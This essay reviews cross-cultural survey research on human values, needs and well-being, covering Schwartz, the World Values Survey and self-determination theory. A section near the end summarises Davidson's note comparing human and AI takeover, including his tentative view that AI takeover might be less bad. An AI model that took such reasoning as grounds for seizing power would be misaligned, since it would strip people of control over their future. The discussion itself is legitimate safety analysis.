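Moral codes leave out much of what people want from life, such as pleasure, success and a safe home. Since the 1980s, psychologists and political scientists have surveyed people in about a hundred countries on these goods and on duties such as honesty and obedience. Their surveys are the broadest evidence on whether people rank goods in the same order.

### Ten values on a circle

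Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, describes values as desirable goals that apply across many situations and guide people's lives. This definition includes security but excludes thirst. He reasoned that people everywhere have to meet their bodily needs, get along with one another and keep their groups going, and he derived ten kinds of value from these requirements.

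| Value | Goal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | freedom, creativity |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | enjoying life |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambition |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
| Security | Safety and stability | social order |
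| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or break rules | politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | humility, devoutness |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | honesty, helpfulness |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | equality, social justice |

The values form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, while those on opposite sides tend to conflict. Achievement, for example, conflicts with benevolence. A surgeon who spends her evenings on research that could make her famous has less time for her sick brother. If she visits him instead, she acts on benevolence, and also on the neighbouring value of conformity, because her family expects her to go.

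Schwartz summarises the circle with two broad oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

### The test in 44 countries

Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most samples were of schoolteachers or university students. Participants rated 56 specific values, such as wealth and forgiveness, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). For each sample, a computer drew a map that placed two items close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. Schwartz then checked whether the items for each broader value formed a region, and whether the regions were in the predicted order.

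The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the one between self-enhancement and self-transcendence appeared in 94. Only ten samples matched the full circle of ten values exactly, though all but one came closer than expected by chance. The match was somewhat better in Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Schwartz concluded that the two oppositions are very nearly universal but that the exact order of the values is not.

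The analysis did not support an eleventh value that Schwartz had considered, spirituality, which included inner harmony and meaning in life. Its items formed a region in only 42% of samples. Some individual items also seemed to mean different things in different places. "Mature love" fell among the benevolence items in 53% of samples and in a neighbouring region in another 22%, so in the remaining quarter people apparently associated it with other values.

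This agreement is about how values are related, not how highly people rank them. In two countries, the people who care most about power may care least about equality, even if people in one country want power much more on average than people in the other. Part of the structure may come from the meanings of the words, since anyone who understands "obedient" and "daring" can see that it is hard to be both.

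In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the ten values into 19, for example by separating personal security from the security of society. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, describe a later test with 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, which supported the circle. In their own survey of 9,590 Chinese people, more than half of them under 18, the circle broadly held, but some values were out of place. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 already showed the broad structure found in adults. The children came from Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand, so the study doesn't show whether the same is true outside countries with a largely European heritage.

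### How people rank the ten values

Schwartz asked for ratings because people find it hard to rank a long list, and because they may consider two values equally important. Ratings don't force anyone to choose, so an enthusiastic person can rate everything highly. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores, as GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends:

centred score = rating of one value − the person's average rating of all values

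After the correction, someone who rates benevolence 6 and everything else about 5 has much the same priorities as someone who rates benevolence 4 and everything else about 3. The correction removes differences in how people use the scale, but it would also hide a real difference if the first person cared more about everything.

In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average value priorities in more than 50 nations. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism ranked near the top almost everywhere, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked near the bottom. This is some of the best evidence that cultures hold the same values and also rank them similarly. As with ratings of faces, though, national averages can agree closely even when individuals within each nation disagree.

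Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined both kinds of agreement with three data sets:

- students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people)
- representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359 people)
- representative samples from 62 countries in the World Values Survey (84,887 people).

Each data set measured values with a different questionnaire. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People everywhere largely agreed that values connected with autonomy (acting by one's own choice), relatedness (being close to others) and competence (being good at things) were highly important. Only conformity fitted the idea of culture as something people share within a country but not across countries.

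The Chinese results fit this exception fairly well. Wang and colleagues' respondents rated the security of society highest and power lowest. The paper also cites an earlier Chinese survey in which following rules came first and power came near the bottom. People in China thus seem to agree with the rest of the world about what matters least, but they put more weight on order and obedience than people in most countries.

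*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* estimates the role of culture by comparing 144,857 workers from 31 language groups. Language group accounted for 7% to 17% of the variance in values, depending on the value. For comparison, the study also measured personality, which few people think culture determines. Language group accounted for 3% to 12% of the variance in personality, not significantly less than for values.

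### What culture means if people don't share it

If people in the same country differ so much in their priorities, it isn't obvious what it means for a country to have a culture. In a 2014 article, Schwartz argued that a society's culture is a system of values outside the minds of its members. This system underlies institutions such as schools, courts and firms, and puts pressure on everyone who lives with those institutions. For example, a pupil whose school publishes every child's exam rank feels pressure to achieve whether or not she cares about success. People respond to the pressure differently, so those who share a culture can still have different priorities.

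Schwartz thinks national averages are still useful because individual differences mostly cancel out, leaving some evidence of the pressure that people in a country share. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, object that averaging individual scores is too inaccurate a way to measure a culture's values.

In his reply, Schwartz reconciles national culture with the small share of variance in values that lies between countries, but only by no longer treating culture as a set of priorities that a country's people share. Two countries could reward very different conduct even if their citizens gave much the same answers when asked what they care about.

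### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has been repeated in many countries every few years. According to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), its trained interviewers usually question a representative sample of at least 1,200 people face to face in each country. The survey therefore reaches many people whom the online surveys of love and morality miss, including those who can't read.

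The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, deference to authority and strong family ties, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and go with distrust of outsiders, to self-expression values, which stress personal choice, tolerance and a say in public decisions. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, place ten countries as follows:

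| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional** | Egypt, India | Brazil, United States |
| **Secular-rational** | China, Russia | Canada, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom |

Each point on the map is a country's average. The United States is on the traditional side because Americans are, on average, religious for a rich country, but millions of Americans have no religion and would fall nearer to Germany. The map can also make small differences between countries look large, because it is scaled to fill the page and doesn't show how much people within each country differ.

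Inglehart thought that people who grow up secure give more weight to self-expression because they can take survival for granted. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* contrasts this with the view that economies could not develop until values based on reason and humanism had replaced ethnocentrism and strong religious customs. There is some evidence for both. According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel studied "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, in 49 nations. He found that wealth predicted later growth in these values, and that the values predicted later growth in wealth. But he had to estimate some of the earlier scores by projecting later trends backwards, because many countries joined the survey late.

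If Inglehart is right, part of the disagreement between countries comes from their circumstances. A farmer who fears a bad harvest and an office worker with a pension may have similar dispositions but rank safety and freedom differently. If their incomes became more similar, their priorities might too.

### Four decades of divergence

Many theorists expected trade, schooling and mass media to make values more alike around the world. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the World Values Survey, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. They then used the standard deviation to measure how far apart the averages were.

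The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% for whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in children. Questions more closely related to emancipative values diverged more (a correlation of 0.54), whereas a question's connection with religious or secular values made no significant difference. Jackson and Medvedev give Australia and Pakistan as an example:

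| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is important in a child | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce can be justified (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Pakistan and Australia moved in opposite directions on obedience. On divorce, Pakistani views hardly changed, while Australians became much more accepting. The two countries were already some way apart on divorce, but the average respondent in both considered it more wrong than right. Part of the agreement they have since lost was therefore a shared disapproval of divorce.

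On the seven most divergent questions, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while average answers in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. *Cultures and Persons* differs somewhat, reporting that emancipative values rose in almost every nation but fastest in the most advanced economies. Either pattern would widen the differences between countries if those that were already more permissive changed fastest.

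Countries joined and left the survey over the years, which could have produced a false trend. Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in each of three decades, and again found that values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s. They also allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries, which reduces Galton's problem.

The overall trend is nevertheless small. Averaged over all 40 questions, the spread grew by about 0.004 per round on the scale from 0 to 1. On the seven most divergent questions, it levelled off after the fifth round, which ended in 2009. Values also became more alike within regions, so a Pakistani might find Australians harder to understand than 40 years ago but people in nearby countries easier.

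### Subjects on which countries differ most

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, used the sixth round of the World Values Survey to measure how far the answers of different groups overlap. If two groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width, then

overlap = 2 × Φ(−*d* / 2)

where *d* is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large, but the two groups still overlap by 69%. Hanel and colleagues compared 86,272 people from 60 countries on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values, trust and moral attitudes.

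| Groups compared | Average overlap | Lowest overlap | Subject with the lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84% | 6% | sexual and personal morality |
| Religious denominations | 91% | 66% | violence, including in the home |
| Income groups | 96% | 79% | left or right in politics |
| Levels of education | 96% | 74% | sexual and personal morality |
| Age groups | 96% | 65% | wanting excitement |
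| Women and men | 97% | 90% | wanting excitement |

The lowest figure concerns acts such as abortion and homosexual relations. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, Pakistanis averaged 1.6 and the Dutch 6.7, so two countries can have almost no agreement on this subject. Similarly, the moral foundations surveys found that purity varied more between nations than any other foundation.

Elsewhere, people in different countries can agree on the main point even when their answers overlap little. Indians' and Libyans' answers about trust in science overlapped by only 42%, but the average person in all 60 countries was on the trusting side of the scale. Rwandans were the most willing to justify domestic and other violence, and their answers overlapped with those of Swedes by only 28%, yet the average Rwandan still thought such violence more wrong than right. Of 41,821 comparisons, only 274,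 all between countries, had both an overlap below 50% and typical answers more than half the scale apart.

Like a low ICC, a high overlap doesn't mean that individuals agree, since two countries divided in the same way overlap completely. The 84% figure shows that a foreigner's answer is often one that many of a person's compatriots would also give, but that person may disagree with those compatriots.

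### Country, religion and income

Zhu and colleagues studied this disagreement within countries. In the latest round of the World Values Survey, Americans' answers to nearly half of the questions were at least about as varied as a 50:30:20 split between three options. They also trained a statistical model to predict individual answers from personal details. For some kinds of values, religion, income or occupation was a considerably better predictor than country.

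This seems to contradict Hanel and colleagues, who found larger differences between countries than between religions or income groups, but both results can be right. Hanel and colleagues compared group averages across 22 variables, while Zhu and colleagues looked for the best predictor on particular subjects. Country may matter most overall but less than income when the question is about money. The personal details also overlap. If a model's input already includes that someone is Hindu and speaks Hindi, adding that the person lives in India does little to improve its predictions.

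Small national differences can add up over many questions. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 people from each of five countries and trained a model to identify a person's country from all of their survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The answers may have covered religious practice and opinions about institutions as well as values, which would make the task easier.

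This is compatible with an overlap of 84%, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.4. With that overlap, a guess about which of two countries a person came from, based on their answer to one question, would be right only 58% of the time. If 25 questions each separated the countries by 0.4 standard deviations and the answers were otherwise unrelated, their sum would separate the countries by 0.4 × √25 = 2 standard deviations. The overlap would then be 32%, and a guess based on the sum would be right 84% of the time. Real answers are related to one another, so it would take more than 25 questions to reach that accuracy. Countries can therefore have recognisable profiles even though nationality is a poor guide to a person's view on most single questions.

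### The limits of questionnaires

All of these results depend on what people say they value. A man may tell an interviewer that he values honesty and then cheat on his taxes. People may also hide unpopular views. Where homosexuality is a crime, someone who thinks it justifiable has good reason not to say so to a stranger, so surveys could exaggerate the gap between countries.

People also tend to judge themselves against those around them. Someone from a very polite town may rate politeness as only moderately important because everyone there seems to care about it more. This would make countries look more similar than they are. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for differences in how people use rating scales, and concluded that neither could explain the consensus they found.

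Answers may also depend on the time of year. In *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026) analysed questionnaires that 31,981 Americans completed on a website over 13 years. The importance respondents gave to conformity, power, achievement and benevolence rose and fell twice a year. Different people answered each week, so the cycle could partly reflect who visited the site in each season, such as students during term. But if the season can influence answers, surveying countries in different months may produce small differences unrelated to culture.

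Western researchers chose most of the questions. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose survey of 36 values preceded Schwartz's, drew partly on interviews in Michigan. Schwartz wrote his first versions in English and Hebrew and invited local researchers to add values they thought were missing. They added values in 19 samples, and nearly all fitted one of the ten types. This is some evidence that he had overlooked little, though people who start with a list of 56 values may not think far beyond it. Schwartz limits his conclusions to literate cultures.

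The choice of questions also affects how much disagreement surveys find. Researchers interested in modernisation have good reason to ask about divorce and obedience, but little reason to ask whether it is good to have friends or to see one's children grow up. Schwartz's list of 56 values includes mature love, a world of beauty and being curious, but has no item for play or music. His survey therefore can't show how highly people rank either, though the evidence that they are present everywhere is among the strongest for any good.

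## Psychological needs in well-being data

Value surveys record what people say they want, which may differ from what is good for them. A man whose friends have often disappointed him may tell an interviewer that he doesn't need close friends, yet be happier when he has them. Well-being researchers can detect such cases because they measure how well people's lives are going and look for the experiences that accompany a better life. If those experiences are the same everywhere, people share something important, whether or not they would call it a value.

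### Three needs

According to self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, everyone has three basic psychological needs:

- *Autonomy* is acting willingly, with a sense of choice, instead of feeling pressured or controlled.
- *Competence* is feeling able to achieve what one sets out to do.
- *Relatedness* is feeling close and connected to other people.

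*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) compares these needs to vitamins. People who lack a vitamin become ill even if they have never heard of it, and on this theory people who lack autonomy suffer even if their culture places little value on it.

Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean willingness. Some psychologists have instead understood it as independence, which would make it a largely Western ideal. A young woman who studies medicine on her parents' advice, because she trusts them, acts autonomously even though she isn't acting independently. Her cousin acts independently when he moves to the city alone, but if he goes only because his friends mock anyone who stays at home, he isn't acting autonomously. Chen and colleagues cite studies of adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that measured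 willingness and independence separately, and they report that willingness is more closely related to well-being.

This distinction may explain a 1999 experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. White American children were most motivated by tasks they had chosen themselves, but Asian American children were most motivated when they thought their mothers had chosen the tasks. Supporters of the theory can reply that the Asian American children willingly adopted their mothers' choices. To test this, researchers would have to ask the children whether they felt pressured. Without such a test, autonomy could mean any way of acting that makes people happy, and the theory would be as empty as Geertz thought most universals were.

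### Need satisfaction in four countries

Chen and colleagues tested whether people benefit only from the needs they value. They first surveyed 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian psychology students about how far each need was satisfied, how important it was to them, and their self-esteem and symptoms of depression. The test rests on a model of this form:

well-being = *b*₁ × satisfaction + *b*₂ × importance + *b*₃ × (satisfaction × importance) + other influences

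If people benefited more from needs they valued, *b*₃ would be clearly positive.

| Need | Link between satisfaction and well-being | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Competence | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Relatedness | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Each link is measured in standard deviations, with the other two needs held constant. Autonomy and competence were linked to well-being, about equally in both countries. Relatedness had no separate link with well-being, though on its own it correlated with self-esteem. None of the three values of *b*₃ differed significantly from zero.

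This result is weaker than it looks because the sample probably contained few people who didn't care about autonomy or friendship, and the theory's boldest prediction is about those people. The average importance ratings ranged from 3.93 to 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another weakness is that the Chinese pupils' answers to the three autonomy questions were only loosely related to one another.

The team wrote a better questionnaire for a second study, of 1,051 students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. They started with 42 statements and dropped those that worked badly, including four that seemed to have different meanings in different countries. In Chinese, for example, feeling "free to do things my own way" may suggest independence more than willingness. Dropping such statements makes the countries easier to compare, but may also remove evidence of real differences in how people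 understand autonomy.

With the 24 remaining statements, satisfaction of each need, including relatedness, predicted life satisfaction and vitality, and frustration of each need predicted symptoms of depression. These links again did not vary significantly with how much people wanted more of a need. When the team combined the three needs, the differences in the links between countries fell just short of significance. If the links were truly equal, samples would differ at least this much about 7% of the time. Each country supplied fewer than 150 people to this analysis, so it could easily have missed moderate differences.

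The questionnaire has since worked in other places. *Basic Psychological Needs, Passion, and Well-Being at Work* reports that an Arabic version kept the same structure among physical education teachers in Tunisia. In all these studies, however, the questions about needs overlap with the questions about well-being. A depressed person is likely to agree with "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make", which is one of the statements about frustrated competence, so part of the link between needs and well-being may come from people describing the same mood twice.

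### Needs in 123 countries

In 2011 the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener published a much broader test, using answers from about 60,000 people in 123 countries to the Gallup World Poll. Their list of needs included food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. People whose needs were met reported greater well-being in every region of the world. Having food and shelter was most closely related to how people judged their lives overall, while having social support and respect was most closely related to pleasant feelings. Which need seems most important therefore depends partly on how researchers measure well-being.

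Tay and Diener also tested Abraham Maslow's idea that people turn to love and esteem only once they are fed and safe. People did tend to meet the basic needs first. But each need was associated with well-being largely regardless of whether the others were met, so a hungry person with friends typically had higher well-being than a hungry person without any. This counts against the view that love and respect matter only to people in comfortable circumstances.

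Chen and colleagues point out that the poll's questions did not come from self-determination theory, and that Tay and Diener did not test whether the questions meant the same thing in every country. The poll is therefore better evidence that needs of roughly this kind matter in most countries than that they matter equally across countries.

### The Global Flourishing Study

The largest recent survey of this kind is designed to question the same people every year for five years. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round, which covered 202,898 people in nationally representative samples from 22 countries. These countries contain about half the world's population, according to *The psychometric network of individual flourishing*. Participants answered 12 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, two each about happiness, health, meaning, character,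 relationships and financial security.

Indonesia had the highest average (8.10) and Japan the lowest (5.89). Several poorer countries scored higher than richer ones. Kenya averaged 7.28 and Nigeria 7.37, compared with 7.10 in Sweden and 6.79 in the United Kingdom. Differences between countries account for only about 8% of the variance, as calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, so a person's country does little to predict how well they say their life is going.

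With all the countries combined, married people averaged 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. People with a job averaged 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. Those who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. These comparisons don't establish causes, since healthy and cheerful people may find it easier to marry, keep a job or attend services.

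In these data, well-being was flat at about 7.03 from ages 18 to 49 and then rose to 7.36 among people 80 or older. This was unexpected, because many earlier studies had found that well-being dips in middle age, with the young and old better off. Young adults had apparently lost their usual advantage over the middle-aged, although a single round of data can't separate the effect of being young from that of belonging to a particular generation.

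The survey tests the theory of needs only indirectly, because two of the 12 questions concern relationships but none concerns autonomy. The index also depends on some agreement about values. VanderWeele and colleagues chose aspects of life they thought most cultures would consider good, and left spiritual well-being out of the index because religions disagree about it. Someone who thinks closeness to God matters far more than health could therefore score low and still be living well by their own standards.

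### High satisfaction with little money

Richer countries usually report better lives. In the Gallup World Poll, no country with a national income below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5 out of 10. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, therefore found it striking that 2,966 people at 19 rural sites around the world averaged 6.8, although most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person. The team estimated income from the value of things people had bought, such as tools, phones and motorbikes. Seven of the sites illustrate the range:

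| Site | People | Average satisfaction | Purchased goods per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala | 70 | 8.6 | $560 |
| Juruá River, Brazil | 163 | 8.4 | $232 |
| Shangri-La county, China | 174 | 7.9 | $3,149 |
| Tsimane' territory, Bolivia | 188 | 6.3 | $141 |
| Kumbungu, Ghana | 174 | 5.5 | $40 |
| Ordos Desert, China | 316 | 5.3 | $4,376 |
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | 145 | 5.1 | $4 |

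Wealthier households were somewhat more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5% of the differences between individuals, while a model that also included people's villages explained 35%. Something about life in particular villages therefore mattered much more than possessions. Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support and trust, though they did not measure either. *Happy without money*, a study in two countries, also found the highest satisfaction where people used money least. For *Happy just because*, researchers asked people in three Indigenous societies to explain their answers. People in all three mentioned health and, to a lesser extent, social life, but many who were satisfied gave no detailed reason. Average satisfaction in these societies was only slightly above neutral, so small-scale societies are not uniformly contented.

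### Question wording and response style

Part of the contrast with the Gallup poll comes from the wording of the question. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top and to say which step they are on, which may make them think about money and status. Galbraith and colleagues asked how satisfied people were. The latest World Values Survey also asks about satisfaction, and in countries that Gallup covers too, its averages were a point higher than the ladder averages. It also showed no significant link between satisfaction and national income. Subtracting a point from the small-scale average would still leave 5.8, above every poor country in the Gallup poll, but the gap would be much smaller.

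The ladder also seems to favour particular countries. In *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which compared 162 countries, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland came top on the ladder but 13th, 22nd and 12th on a broader score that included purpose and character. The finding in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, which uses data from the Global Flourishing Study, is another reason not to treat the ladder and life-satisfaction questions as interchangeable.

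Numerical scales can be unfamiliar too. At some sites interviewers had people point to a place on a line instead, and this made little difference. Sites where interviewers gave examples of good and bad experiences averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only four such sites, the test could hardly have ruled out an effect. In Kumbungu the standard deviation was 0.5, so nearly all 174 people answered 5 or 6. They may have been about equally satisfied, or they may have thought a middling number was the proper answer to give a visitor.

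### How happy people want to be

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for treating happiness, usually measured as life satisfaction, as the final goal to which everything else contributes. Other traditions give more weight to harmony, meaning or spirituality. Some Buddhist teachings, for example, hold that endlessly pursuing happiness leads to frustration and neglect of others. Krys and colleagues propose that happiness is one component of a good life and that its importance varies between cultures.

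Two combined surveys covered about 20,000 people in 66 countries. Participants rated how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with statements about, for example, being satisfied with their life. In the larger survey, of 12,819 people in 49 countries, 97% thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15% chose the maximum. In Germany and Iceland, about 85% set the ideal at "very happy" or above, while in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan, at least 70% set it lower.

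Countries that were more individualistic, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic had higher ideals (a correlation of 0.56, or 0.51 after adjusting for how satisfied people actually were). Latin Americans were comparatively happy but had lower ideals than northwestern Europeans, so people don't simply idealise whatever they have. Krys and colleagues suggest that mild winters and less disease allowed northwestern Europeans to aim higher. This is speculative, since the region differs from others in many other ways.

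The team calls the differences substantial, reporting a gap of 1.93 standard deviations between northwestern Europe and the rest of the world. But that figure is based on the spread of country averages, which vary much less than individuals do. On the nine-point scale, the averages were 7.45 and 6.51. The question is also ambiguous, because a perfect person might be less satisfied if perfection includes always wanting to improve, as it does for many Japanese people.

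Response style could contribute to the Japanese result, as it may have done in the moral foundations survey. But it explains the overall pattern poorly. Krys and colleagues report that people in less developed countries choose extreme answers more often, which should have raised their ideals above those of northwestern Europeans.

Krys and colleagues also cite a finding that about half of the variance in how important people consider religion lies between countries, far more than for most values. If many people want a religious life above all else, a nation's average satisfaction may be a poor measure of whether they have one.

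Defenders of self-determination theory can accept all this. People may need autonomy and company even if they aim at harmony or salvation. *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* argues that governments should measure the satisfaction of these needs alongside happiness, instead of assuming that happiness covers everything. Chen and colleagues' results partly support the theory's defenders, because the benefits of satisfying each need did not depend on how much people valued or wanted it. But their measures of benefit included life satisfaction and self-esteem, which are open to the same objection. The links with depression are more persuasive, since hardly any tradition values hopelessness. A stronger test would be whether people with satisfied needs also live better by local standards, such as harmony with their families.

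### From needs to values

If everyone needs autonomy, relatedness and competence, that would help explain why people in many countries rank values connected with them so highly. People may notice that company and skill improve their lives, and so encourage their children to seek both. But someone can need friends without valuing them, and people can also value things they don't need, such as the welfare of great-grandchildren they will never meet. Well-being data can't capture the value of such things if they don't affect how the person feels.

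People can also share the same needs and still rank goods differently. In the Belgian and Chinese samples, competence had a slightly stronger link with well-being than autonomy did, but this doesn't mean that anyone would give up freedom to become more skilful. A woman who leaves a job she is good at to nurse her father may lose satisfaction and still think she made the right choice.

The theory also allows people to meet the same need in very different ways. Chen and colleagues expect some people to feel autonomous when they follow the advice of someone they respect, and others when they make their own decisions. Two people who need autonomy equally might therefore each dislike the other's life. Satisfying one person's need may also frustrate another's, for example if a father feels capable when he guides his son's career but the son feels free only when he chooses it himself.

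## From shared values to one person's version of them

A father and son may both say in a survey that success is very important to them, but have different careers in mind. Their answers would match because the survey measures the general value and not its realization, the particular form the value takes in one culture or one person's life. To learn about realizations, researchers have to ask for examples.

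### Examples of 23 values in three countries

Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, most of them students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which a particular value mattered and what people did in them. The study covered 23 of the 56 values on Schwartz's list, and about 35 people in each country answered for each value.

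Some of the examples clearly reflected local conditions. Indians mentioned caste when they wrote about equality, and Brazilians mentioned electric fences when they wrote about their families' security. But people in the same country differed so much that few national differences stood out. In Brazil and Britain, only seven examples each came from at least half of the people asked about the value, and in India none did. The gap between two countries reached 50 percentage points in only two cases. Among Brazilians, 62% gave throwing rubbish in a bin as an example of protecting the environment, compared with 3% of Indians. Among Britons, 57% gave making art as an example of creativity, compared with 6% of Indians. The Indian figures are doubtful, because most of the Indian participants were writing in a second language and the researchers struggled to interpret their answers. With such small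 groups, the study could also have missed moderate differences.

Hanel and colleagues then tested whether people recognise each other's examples. They gave 427 Brazilian and 250 British students short descriptions of behaviour and asked which of six values each one promoted. For 86 of 137 descriptions, the value that had prompted the example was clearly the most popular answer in both countries. Students often matched examples correctly even when mainly people in the other country had suggested them. Large disagreements were rare, but a few were striking:

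| Description | Most common choice in Brazil | Most common choice in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | pleasure (84%) | freedom (75%) |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | self-discipline (84%) | freedom (83%) |
| Customer service | social justice (61%) | helpfulness (83%) |

A short list of answers probably made agreement easier, as it did in the experiments on facial expressions. Recognising an example is also easier than wanting it. A Briton can see how an electric fence protects a family and still not want to live behind one. Hanel and colleagues also cite a finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do, but support gender equality less. A Turkish man and a Swedish woman could both rank equality among their highest values and disagree about whether she should have the same rights as her brother.

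### Davidson's argument from narrow variance

People can tolerate much of this disagreement as long as each can live by their own version. It would matter much more if one person could impose their version on everyone. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over the world. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, compares this danger with that of an AI seizing power for itself.

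Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. But the relevant comparison is with people who seize power, who are probably worse than average. He suggests that people's values may vary fairly little, since most people like "happiness, games, love, pleasure, and friendships", whereas nobody knows what future AI systems will value. If so, the worst AI systems could be much worse than the worst people, even if the average AI is better.

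A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose goodness follows a bell curve, and only those who score below −2 would seize power.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Average among those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | −3.6 |

The AI systems are better on average, but those that would seize power are worse than the people who would.

This argument is only one step in the essay, but Davidson ends up leaning towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad. One reason is that humans also vary enormously in how moral they are, and someone who takes over the world is likely to be unusually self-obsessed. Such a person might also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be. He also doubts that the threshold in the argument is quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law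 and other people's freedom than on what they want in the long run.

Readers on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about how much shared human nature would protect people under a human ruler. One argued that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, so the ruler would at least want people around. Another replied that a ruler could satisfy such desires by making everyone cower, or might come to prefer AI companions. Some thought a human takeover would be easier to recover from, because people die and change their minds, but a ruler with advanced AI might be able to prevent both.

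The evidence on love and play supports Davidson's list, but the list is weak evidence for narrow variance. The list covers things people like to have, while his scale measures how well they would treat others. A ruler can love games and friendship without caring whether anyone else has either.

### How far apart two people are

The between-country share of variance can help to estimate how much a person would lose under someone else's values. Suppose the total variance of some value among all people is 1, and a share *r* of it lies between countries. Each person's score is then a country average plus a personal departure from it. For two people chosen at random,

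expected squared difference, same country = 2(1 − *r*)

expected squared difference, different countries = 2

Two people from the same country share a country average, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference between their personal departures from that average. If they come from different countries, the difference between the country averages also contributes. The table applies the formula to three values from earlier surveys, starting with Kowal and colleagues' question about whether people would marry without love.

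| Value | *r* | Two compatriots | Two people from different countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of love in marriage | 0.073 | 1.85 | 2 |
| Purity | 0.30 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Importance of religion | about 0.5 | about 1 | 2 |

A person who worries about living under someone else's idea of love would therefore gain little from a ruler of their own nationality. They would gain much more from being governed by the world's average view, since a random person's expected squared difference from it is only 1. For religion, a ruler of their own nationality would help about as much as the world's average view would.

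Individuals can disagree no matter how low the share is, but the formula can't show how serious their disagreement is, because it measures the distance between two people relative to how much everyone varies. If everyone rated love between 90 and 95 out of 100, two people could be far apart by this measure and still agree for most practical purposes.

### Ten goods at once

People care about many goods, and a ruler who shares most of them may still lack one. Suppose 90% of people hold each of ten goods dear, and that holding one makes a person no more or less likely to hold another. The share who hold all ten is

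0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

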